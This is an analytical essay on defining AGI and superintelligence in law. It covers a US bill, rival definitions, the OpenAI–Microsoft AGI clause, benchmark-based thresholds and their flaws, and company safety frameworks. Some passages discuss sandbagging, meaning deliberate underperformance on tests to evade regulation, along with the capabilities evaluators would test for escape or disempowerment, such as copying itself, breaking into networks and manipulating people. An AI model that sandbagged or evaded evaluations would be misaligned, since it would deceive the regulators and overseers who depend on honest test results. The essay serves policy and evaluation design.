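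The summary also doesn't say who would decide that a system was superintelligent. The new department would monitor advanced models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, with advice from a board of experts. But in a prosecution, a court would have to decide whether the definition applied, presumably after hearing from experts who disagreed about all the choices above.

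### Rival definitions give different verdicts

Researchers trying to make AGI measurable have filled these gaps in different ways. *Levels of AGI*, by researchers at DeepMind, rates systems by how well and how widely they perform. A general system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and "Competent" if it reaches the median of skilled adults. Higher levels lead up to "Superhuman", which means outperforming everyone. The researchers placed the chatbots of 2023 at "Emerging". As Aguilera Briones notes, they thought "Competent" matched most earlier ideas of AGI, and no public system had reached it.

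*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, takes a psychometric approach. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is close to the wording of the Sanders–Casar summary. It tests ten abilities drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which the EU's advisers also used, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. With the equal weights chosen, a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, and a court would have to decide whether such a system matched a well-educated adult.

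The computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how well it performs. By this definition, a program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games has shown skill but not much intelligence. His ARC-AGI benchmarks use puzzles that people solve easily without special training. In 2025 the best entry in the ARC-AGI competition solved 24% of the private problems.

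Aguilera Briones compared definitions of AGI by applying them to the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper uses a framework called DAF-AGI to group definitions by what they count as an achievement, then rate them on five criteria and examine who wrote each one, who profits from it and who may revise it.

| What the definition counts | Did the claim of AGI hold, on 2024–2025 evidence? |
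|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes |
| Position in a classification of capabilities | No |
| A psychometric profile of abilities | No |
| Efficiency in learning new skills | No |
| Replacement of human labour | Undecided without evidence of replacement |
| Nothing, because the term is unfit for a yes-or-no verdict | No verdict given |

One person chose the definitions, grouped them and did the scoring, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that others still need to test the method. The single "yes" is also less informative than it looks, because the claim was about outperforming people on many tasks and was always likely to satisfy a definition that counts tasks. But regardless of the scoring, DeepMind's levels, the psychometric test and Chollet's measure reward different things, and a legislature that wrote "human-level" into a statute without choosing between them would leave the choice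 to a court.

Some of the verdicts are already out of date. Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 makes it much harder than in 2025 to dismiss current models on Chollet's grounds. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human. Anyone who prefers the 62.7% score can still say that the gap remains.

### The best models of late 2026

The best models can now prove major mathematical theorems. But Kelly and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) that these models make visual mistakes few people would make. Whether such models "match or exceed" people depends heavily on the wording of the legal definition.

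- Under the summary's wording, "a broad range of domains or tasks", they probably qualify. They write software, prove theorems, translate and answer questions in law and medicine, and a broad range doesn't have to include everything.
- Under the wording that Stan reports, "most" domains or tasks, the answer depends on who draws up the list and which people the models have to beat.
- Under the draft treaty's definition, "all cognitive tasks", they don't qualify, because seeing is a cognitive task and they still do some of it badly.

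Roll Call notes that superintelligence generally refers to AI beyond AGI, which is supposed to equal human reasoning. A definition that a system can meet by *matching* people therefore covers AGI too, which would surprise many people who heard that Congress was considering a ban on superintelligence. The sponsors might not mind, since they want to stop the development of more powerful models anyway. But Casar has also said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he is excited about medical breakthroughs, and the definition may cover the models most likely to produce them.

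The strictest wording has the opposite fault. It would allow a system that could take over a country's communications but sometimes miscounted the objects in a picture, even though that weakness wouldn't make anyone safer. Current models' abilities are so uneven that an overall comparison with people can overstate or understate the danger. This is a problem for those who want the law to define such AI directly, because their case depended on overall superiority mattering more than separate abilities.

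They could reply that the unevenness is temporary, and that a system superior to people at everything would be dangerous whatever happens before then. That may be right, but a ban that applied only at that point would leave very little time to enforce it.

### Disempowering humanity

The second alternative depends on whether a system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That makes it a capability threshold, though an unusually ambitious one, rather than a comparison with human minds. It also comes closest to stating what the bill's supporters fear.

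This definition has similar gaps. It is unclear how many people a system would have to disempower. The summary treats "undermining the U.S. government" as one way of doing so, which could mean anything from causing the state to collapse to running a successful campaign of false rumours during an election. The conditions the system operates under matter even more. A model on an isolated computer can't execute anything, but thousands of copies with bank accounts, internet access and human helpers might be able to do a great deal. The definition would have to specify which of these situations counts and what defences the system would face.

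Nobody can run the decisive test, and a simulation would have the same limits as the replica of a hospital's network. Evaluators would probably divide the task into parts and test each one, such as whether the AI can break into networks, copy itself to new machines, obtain money or manipulate people. That would again give them a list of separate abilities, although they could test some of them in combination.

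*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* makes a related criticism of proposals that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. It argues that regulation has to act before the harm occurs, so it needs clear thresholds for the dangerous conditions that precede the harm. The essay's model is the nuclear treaties, which it says succeeded because they banned concrete precursors. It also calls for strict liability, under which a prosecutor or regulator needn't prove intent.

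This criticism applies only partly to the Sanders–Casar bill. The second alternative covers the capacity to disempower humanity, so officials could act before anyone was disempowered. The bill also bans precursors, but a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is far less concrete than enriched uranium, which an inspector can weigh. The essay's remedy, strict liability, would also make Reason's complaint worse. Reason already objects that recklessness is enough to commit the crime, and under strict liability even a careful developer who misjudged a vague threshold would be liable.

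### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft tried something similar in a contract. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for rights to its technology, but those rights didn't extend to AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had built one. OpenAI would therefore make the decision that let it keep its most valuable technology.

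In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach it once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. This definition is easier to apply than a comparison with human workers, but it has very little to do with intelligence. It might include a very profitable advertising system and would exclude a brilliant scientific system that made no money.

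The software developer Willison (2026) collects the later statements. In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they dropped the clause. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI will pay it a share of revenue through 2030. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, both companies said the new terms would bring more clarity and predictability.

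The contract changed a few months before Brockman said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Under the old contract, such a remark could have started an expensive dispute, but by September it had no contractual effect. AGI Society notes that neither Brockman nor NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that "AGI has arrived", specified a definition or a test.

The history suggests that even two well-advised companies struggled to use AGI as a trigger. They could use calendar dates instead to settle who gets paid, but legislators can't do the same because a date doesn't indicate whether a model is dangerous. The panel is a more useful precedent because it took the final decision away from the party with the most to gain. Aguilera Briones wants any definition of AGI to disclose that kind of conflict of interest. The Sanders–Casar bill would reverse the incentive, giving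 a developer who now boasts of having built AGI a strong reason to deny it.

### Letting an agency fill in the definition

Supporters of a broad definition can reply that Congress could state the danger in general terms and let an agency choose the comparison group, the tasks and the test conditions. The European Commission did something similar when it set a numerical threshold for "significant generality". The agency could also revise its choices as models improve, which a list fixed in a statute wouldn't allow.

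An earlier Senate bill, Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill describes superintelligence as able to work autonomously for long periods, match human cognition across most domains, and modify itself. But the testing duty depends on a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, so developers would know from the start whether they had to submit a model, and a dispute about superintelligence wouldn't delay the tests. Under the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Secretary of Energy could also propose a new definition of an advanced system by rule.

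The reply is a good answer to the complaint that a broad phrase can never become workable. An agency that published its comparison group and its tests would remove much of the uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues caution that a shared definition wouldn't end disagreement, at least about forecasts. They found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive and how risky it is. Still, a shared definition would let officials argue about the evidence rather than what the term means.

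But once an agency had done this work, developers would follow a rule made up of tests and passing marks, which is a capability threshold. The agency would use the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance" to understand what Congress was worried about, and developers would use the agency's rule to find out what they may build. This division of labour is useful, but it works less well if the ban takes effect before the agency has written its rules, especially when the penalty is prison, since courts expect criminal laws to give fair warning.

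Casar has started to consider a narrower approach. In November he said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, would be an important priority for the next Congress and might attract Republican support. Such a bill would regulate one ability that evaluators are already trying to measure, instead of comparing AI with human intelligence. According to Reason, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. The larger bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it, so the drafters of a narrower bill would still have to decide whether doubling the pace of progress would break the law.

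## Whether benchmark scores can fix a legal line

An agency that replaces a phrase like "match or exceed" with tests and passing marks needs a way to turn several test scores into a single yes or no. The most concrete proposal comes from the EU, whose AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models as capable as the most advanced ones. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, sets out a full procedure, including an equation that developers could fill in themselves. The three are outside experts, so their proposal doesn't bind the Commission.

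### From four scores to one number

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Principal component analysis is a standard way to summarise scores that rise and fall together. Suppose a school has every pupil's marks in four subjects. Each pupil is a point on a graph with four axes. If pupils who are good at one subject tend to be good at the rest, the points form a long, thin cloud. The analysis finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, known as the first component. A pupil's position along it preserves as much of the difference between pupils as a single number can. A second component captures the largest difference that remains, perhaps between pupils who prefer languages and those who prefer science.

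Applied to AI models, the method has four steps:

1. The regulator chooses benchmarks and collects the scores of many models.
2. She standardises the scores on each benchmark, by subtracting the average and dividing by a measure of how widely the scores vary. Otherwise a test with widely spread scores would dominate.
3. She runs the analysis, which gives each benchmark a weight in the first component. A model's overall score is the weighted sum of its standardised scores.
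4. She picks a reference model that she considers borderline. Its overall score becomes the threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public and cheap, and that the best models haven't yet mastered. As a rough guide, a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. They propose six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, GPQA-diamond has 198 very hard science questions, MATH-level-5 is the hardest tier of a set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. The other two, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, test longer software and machine-learning tasks.

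They demonstrated the method on the first four. Once the averages and spreads are folded into the weights, the equation is:

score = 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond − 5.25

Each test score is a fraction between 0 and 1, and a model with average results on all four tests gets an overall score of 0. The weights look unequal mainly because scores vary more on some tests than on others. After standardisation, each test has 23% to 26% of the total weight.

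### GPT-4o and Mistral Large

Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as their example reference. The next model down in their ranking is Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral.

| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-4o: score | GPT-4o: weight × score | Mistral Large: score | Mistral Large: weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.9110 | 0.697 | 1.8122 |
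| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.4355 | 0.419 | 1.3701 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.0948 | 0.556 | 1.2788 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.7860 | 0.866 | 1.7147 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 | | −5.25 |
| Total | | | 0.977 | | 0.926 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues report totals of 0.993 and 0.942, each 0.016 higher than the totals above. The difference comes from rounding, since the printed weights have only two decimal places. This would be harmless in a research paper, but in a law it would be awkward, because a developer who put GPT-4o's scores into the printed equation would get a total below the threshold that GPT-4o is supposed to define. A regulator would therefore have to publish the unrounded weights.

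The gap between the two models is 0.051 with either set of totals. One percentage point on GPQA-diamond adds 0.0327 to a model's total, so about 1.6 more points would have closed the gap. That is just over three of the benchmark's 198 questions, so Mistral Large would have needed four more correct answers to cross the threshold. If the Commission used this threshold, whether Mistral had to evaluate the model for systemic risks and report serious incidents could depend on those four answers.

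A difference of four answers could easily be due to luck. If the 198 questions are a sample of those the test's writers could have asked, a score of 42% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, or seven questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend averaging three runs of this test, which reduces the effect of chance in the model's answers but not in the selection of questions.

Some models will fall close to any numerical threshold, but this is more common with benchmark scores than with training compute, which grows quickly from one generation of large models to the next. A regulator could give borderline models a longer test or let their developers present other evidence.

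### How stable the ranking is

The demonstration covers 33 models, from Meta's small Llama 2 to OpenAI's o3-mini. The first component explains 69% of the variance in their scores, the second 18% and the third 6%. If the four tests were uncorrelated, each component would explain about a quarter. A correlation of 0.6 between every pair of tests would give a first component of roughly 69%, so the tests overlap a good deal but are far from interchangeable.

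Hobbhahn and colleagues checked how much the ranking changed when they altered the data. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When they added random noise to the scores, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, tau was 0.966. When they dropped any one of the four benchmarks, tau stayed between 0.913 and 0.932. Even after they removed 30 of the 33 models, it averaged 0.813. They call the method "sufficiently robust for all practical intents and purposes", though they describe the tests as preliminary.

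This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but a law depends on what happens near the threshold. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and a tau of 0.966 means that nine pairs swapped places. Most models are too far from the threshold for this to matter, but by a rough calculation, noise of that size would put Mistral Large over a threshold of 0.993 about one time in three.

A failed test run can distort a score more than noise does. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model and one of the strongest freely downloadable models of early 2025, came 31st of 33 with a score of −2.658. It kept running out of tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes, before it submitted an answer. It scored 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where random guessing among the four options would earn about 25%.

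Hobbhahn and colleagues disclose this failure and warn that there may be others, which is probably true. In their data, the smaller of the two Llama 2 models scored 73.3% on the hardest mathematics problems, slightly above OpenAI's much more advanced o1-preview. They filled in a few missing scores with statistical estimates, which might explain this result. The equation's averages and weights were also calculated from these data, so errors in testing one model can slightly change the scores of all the others.

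The data were meant only to show that the method can work. A regulator would test more carefully and could, for example, rerun any test on which a model did worse than chance. Still, a regulator who trusted this ranking would have exempted one of the models she most needed to examine.

### The general factor

Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as a measure of "general capabilities". Psychologists have argued about a similar interpretation for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and explained this by a general factor of intelligence he called *g*. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern could arise without any general ability, if each test drew on many small, independent abilities and different tests shared some of them. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), Stephen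 Jay Gould accused believers in *g* of mistaking a mathematical summary for a thing in people's heads. The correlations are well established, but psychologists still disagree about what causes them.

Principal component analysis can't settle this dispute for people or for machines. It produces a first component from any table of scores, and if all the tests correlate positively, it usually gives them all positive weights, whatever causes the correlations. AI models' scores may correlate for mundane reasons. Developers who spend more on training tend to get better results on most tests, and many developers work to improve their scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

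Hobbhahn and colleagues note that earlier studies of language models found between one and three dominant factors, and they caution that the results may be unstable because models and benchmarks keep changing. The component also depends on which tests are included. All four tests in the demonstration use text, and none measures persuasion or the ability to work alone for days.

This matters less for a law than for psychology. A regulator can use the score as an index, much as economists use a price index without believing in a single underlying price. Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version that requires no theory of general ability, in which the regulator scales each score from 0 to 1 and takes a weighted average. With equal weights, GPT-4o gets 63.80% and Mistral Large 63.45%, so their order stays the same.

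But the simpler version also lets the authority choose the weights according to how important it considers each skill. If the authority counted mathematics twice, Mistral Large would rank above GPT-4o. Principal component analysis sets the weights by a statistical convention instead, which is predictable and hard to manipulate but doesn't show that the weights are right for a law about risk.

### The authority's choice of reference model

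The choice of reference model has a much larger effect than the weights, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority. They call their own use of GPT-4o arbitrary and suggest that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. Nine of the 33 models qualify with GPT-4o as the reference, including GPT-4o itself, but only two qualify with o1-preview.

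One proposal is to place the threshold between the least capable of the "most advanced" models and the most capable of the rest. Officials must therefore first decide which models belong to the leading group, and that decision is a policy judgement. The equation is then valuable because it lets them apply the same standard to every other model, including those from companies they have never heard of.

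### Saturation

GPT-4o got 44% on GPQA-diamond in the demonstration. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* now lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. When the best models all score near the top of a test, researchers call the test saturated. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models for this reason. The highest score in its *GPQA Diamond* is 95.45%, which means nine wrong answers.

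Hobbhahn and colleagues propose treating a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum. GPQA-diamond is not yet saturated by that rule, since the top three scores in Vals AI's ranking are 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. However, the rule allows a regulator to assume a lower maximum if some questions have wrong answer keys, and she would probably have to do so for GPQA-diamond.

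*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation without using a fixed maximum score. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the uncertainty in that gap to get a ratio, R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its uncertainty. For the five best GPQA-diamond scores in Vals AI's ranking, the index is about 0.97.

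Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 had a saturation index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high. That count depends on their settings. When they changed how strongly a test's size affects the uncertainty, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but more than three-quarters moved to a different one of the five saturation classes. They also found that keeping test questions private didn't prevent saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

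Saturation is a serious problem for a threshold tied to the most advanced models, because a regulator can't identify the leading group with a test on which nearly every model scores 95%. Under the equation, a perfect score on all four tests gives 4.90, and o3-mini already had 3.11 in early 2025. Saturation matters much less for a fixed threshold. If a legislator wanted to regulate every model at least as good as GPT-4o, she would need a test that can distinguish between models scoring around GPT-4o's 44%, and GPQA-diamond still can. A driving test doesn't become useless because most experienced drivers would pass it. As Akhtar and colleagues point out, saturation of a valid test can mean that models have mastered the task.

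### SWE-bench Verified

A regulator can replace a saturated test, but a faulty or leaked one may mislead her for a while before anyone notices. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, one of the six benchmarks in the proposal. Each of its 500 problems describes a fault in real software, which the model has to fix. The grader then runs tests the model can't see. OpenAI published this version in 2024, after software engineers screened the problems, and it became a standard measure of programming ability.

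OpenAI abandoned the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 difficult problems, chosen because one of the company's models had often failed them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the company concluded that 59.4% had serious faults. In one case the hidden tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair under another name would fail. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for further legitimate progress.

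OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. The problems come from public software projects, which many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. Google's model reproduced the description and solution of one problem when given only its identification number.

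It is less clear how much this inflated scores. According to *BenchChecker* (2026), removing contaminated problems lowers the results of the ten leading entries by up to 11.8%. The drop is more than 20% on problems that would take a person one to four hours and less than 10% on easier ones, so models may rely more on memory when problems are hard. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that many benchmark problems were exposed to contamination but confirmed fewer actual incidents. It also notes that models might do unusually well on SWE-bench Verified partly because people chose the clearest problems for it.

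SWE-Bench Pro, the newer benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement, also proved flawed. The best models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the 731 public problems and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% were broken. It withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presented a revised version with 480 of the 731 problems repaired or removed, after 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. The best system solved 99.4% of the revised set, so the benchmark was already close to saturation.

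A regulator who had adopted the six proposed benchmarks in 2025 would have had problems with three of them by late 2026. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected in 2025 that HumanEval was saturated. Since then, Vals AI has retired GPQA-diamond and OpenAI has rejected SWE-bench Verified.

The two kinds of fault cause opposite legal errors. Contamination raises scores, so the law would cover some models that aren't capable enough to warrant it, and their developers would have good reason to complain. A test that rejects correct answers lowers scores, so the law could miss a capable model, and its developer would have much less reason to report the fault. A regulator should therefore look hardest for faults that make models seem weaker than they are.

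### Settings and effort

A model's score also depends on elicitation, meaning the instructions, tools and effort a tester uses to draw out its abilities. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs of the same model and attributed the difference to test settings. A ten-point difference on this test changes the equation's result by 0.33, more than six times the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

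Mistral Large scored 47.7% in Vals AI's tests, compared with 41.9% in the demonstration. The higher score would easily have passed the demonstration's threshold, set by GPT-4o. But Vals AI also got higher scores for GPT-4o, between 50% and 54% depending on the version, so Mistral Large would again have fallen short if Vals AI's figures were used for both models. A threshold is therefore only meaningful if everyone, including whoever tests the reference model, follows the same procedure.

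Hobbhahn and colleagues specify a test setup in which a model must reason step by step, without worked examples, at a fixed level of randomness. For tests of software work, the model gets a standard set of tools for running commands and editing code. They argue that these tools needn't bring out a model's best performance, because the regulator only has to compare models with one another.

That argument holds only if better tools or more effort would help all models about equally. DeepSeek-R1 is evidence that they may not, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence. Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a group only if at least three of four people had solved its first question, which typically took about a minute. They tested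 18 recent models, asking each question six times.

At their highest effort settings, GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine percentage points higher than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on the exam's main measure. At low effort, GPT-6 Astra lost only 2.5 points, while GPT-6.2 Astra lost at least 18 and fell behind. A regulator who fixed the effort level would therefore also decide which model counted as more capable. The test setup also affects scores. Epoch AI upgraded the tools, test environment and text limits for its *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation in February 2026, and the models it retested scored significantly higher.

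### What counts as success

The exam also shows how much a score depends on the way a tester counts success. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often each model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Even a model that is right 99% of the time would get all 16 answers right only 85% of the time if its errors were independent.

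Suppose a law applied to any model that scored at least 90% on this exam. The number of models covered would depend on how the law counted success:

| What counts as the score | Models at 90% or more, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Chance of at least one right answer in 16 | 18 |
| Average accuracy on a single try | 12 |
| Chance that all 16 answers are right | 1 |

Lawmakers should choose between these measures according to the law's purpose. An attacker can try repeatedly, so a rule about attacks should probably use the first measure. A hospital that relies on a model to read charts needs it to be right every time. The equation uses average accuracy, which fits neither purpose very well. It can still be a sensible way to rank models by general ability, which is all Hobbhahn and colleagues set out to do.

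The exam results show a gap in the proposed set of benchmarks. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, but none of the four tests in the equation requires it. The results don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

### Low scores that suit the developer

Companies normally want high scores, which attract customers, but a legal threshold gives them a reason to underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging.

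Hobbhahn and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Developers may not train on the test questions, either to raise or to lower their scores. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those who do.
- The regulator publishes exact instructions, and perhaps ready-made software, for running each test.
- The regulator can use hidden questions to check the results.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better score than the developer with the methods the developer claims to have used, the regulator's score counts.

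They also expect reputation to help, since customers would take a low score as a sign that the model is poor. This is plausible while customers pay attention to the test, but less so once the industry has stopped using it. OpenAI no longer reports its results on SWE-bench Verified, so a weak score there would now do its reputation very little harm. The deterrent works best with current tests, which also have the shortest record of reliability.

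They also suggest testing models in stages to spare developers unnecessary work, which saves money but makes individual tests more important. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing, and one that did poorly on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would drop out at the next stage. These cutoffs are only illustrative. A mistakenly low score at the first stage would exempt a model before anyone ran the tests that might have revealed the mistake, so the regulator would be wise to check some of the models exempted early itself.

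Developers can assess their own models only if the questions are public, but public questions can end up in training data. Hobbhahn and colleagues would allow a mixture of public and hidden tests. Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. A mixture seems sensible, although evidence from Akhtar and colleagues suggests that keeping questions private won't stop a test from becoming too easy.

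### Revision every six months

Because tests age so quickly, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator review the benchmarks, the threshold, the models and the instructions every six months. An expert group could help replace saturated tests. They also want the law to allow better methods when these become available.

Frequent revision is probably necessary, but it reduces predictability, one of the main attractions of a numerical threshold. A developer who starts a long training run in January can't be sure which tests and passing marks will apply when the model is finished.

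When a regulator replaces a test, she has to calculate new weights, which requires the scores of many models on the new test. Some of those models may no longer be available. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their main results because Google had withdrawn it and was redirecting requests to its successor. If that model had been the legal reference, the regulator could not have directly carried the old threshold over to a new set of tests. She could avoid this problem by keeping access to the reference model, or by testing several models near the threshold on both the old and new benchmarks.

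### Adding safety benchmarks

Even a perfect measure of general ability would leave out much of what worries people about AI. Joaquin Vanschoren, one of the three experts behind the equation, addresses this problem in a companion report, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). The report proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines tests of general capability with tests for the specific harms listed in the EU's code of practice: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

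To limit the cost, he would test in two stages. He would first run cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control on every general-purpose model. More demanding safety tests would then be for models above a minimum capability level and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis.

Vanschoren doesn't say whether a model would need to meet both triggers or only one. If it needed to meet both, the law would not cover a very capable model that refused dangerous requests, even if someone could easily remove its refusals. The 2023 US executive order avoided this loophole. If one trigger were enough, the law would also cover a specialised model with modest general abilities.

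There are legal arguments on both sides. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that under the AI Act high-impact capabilities are necessary for systemic-risk status but not sufficient, since the model must also pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. That favours requiring both. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 operations, even though that is a tenth of the EU's threshold, because the model could help with certain stages of creating a biological threat. A protein model would presumably do very badly on an exam in law or programming, so the four-test equation would not identify it.

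The obstacle is that safety tests are less mature than capability tests, as Vanschoren acknowledges. He considers cybersecurity testing fairly advanced but says tests for manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. Many safety benchmarks cover only a narrow kind of behaviour, and some use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. He recommends public funding for better benchmarks and expects them to need the same six-monthly updates.

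Combining safety scores again raises the question of weights. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) maps 19 public benchmarks to the four risks in the EU's code. It reports that a different rule for combining the results, such as counting only the worst one, can change both the models' ratings and their order. A model that could help with a biological attack isn't safer for being bad at hacking, but an average would make it look safer, so the worst result is arguably the right measure of danger.

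Vanschoren doesn't think a single number can describe a model's risks. He wants benchmarks used alongside red-teaming, in which human experts try to make a model misbehave, and monitoring after release. On that view, a score would be enough to choose which models to examine more closely, but people would still have to judge the findings.

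## How companies have judged whether danger and autonomy thresholds were crossed

AI companies have been judging test results for their own models since September 2023, when Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy. This voluntary policy required stricter safeguards for any model that gained certain dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had published one. These frameworks are the main practical trial of capability thresholds so far. The trial is imperfect because each company writes its own thresholds, tests its own models and can change the rules, but the companies have had to make decisions about real products.

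### The wording of the thresholds

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quote the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

| Company and date | Danger | What the model would have to do |
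|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Known types of chemical or biological weapon | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use one |
| Anthropic, 2026 | New types of chemical or biological weapon | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Automated AI research | Replace all the company's researchers and research engineers, or cause "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress |
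| OpenAI, 2025 | Hacking, "High" level | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Hacking, "Critical" level | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI self-improvement | Produce a new generation of model "in 1/5th the wall-clock time" that it took in 2024, for several months |
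| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Hacking | Give "sufficient uplift with high-impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm on a severe scale |

None of these thresholds mentions intelligence, but some require much more judgment to apply than others. Google DeepMind's wording doesn't specify how much "uplift", the extra help a person gets from a model, is "sufficient". An evaluator using OpenAI's "High" level at least knows to build a defended network and let the model attack it, though she has to decide which defences are reasonable.

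Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds, and most relied on phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". No company stated how probable a given harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

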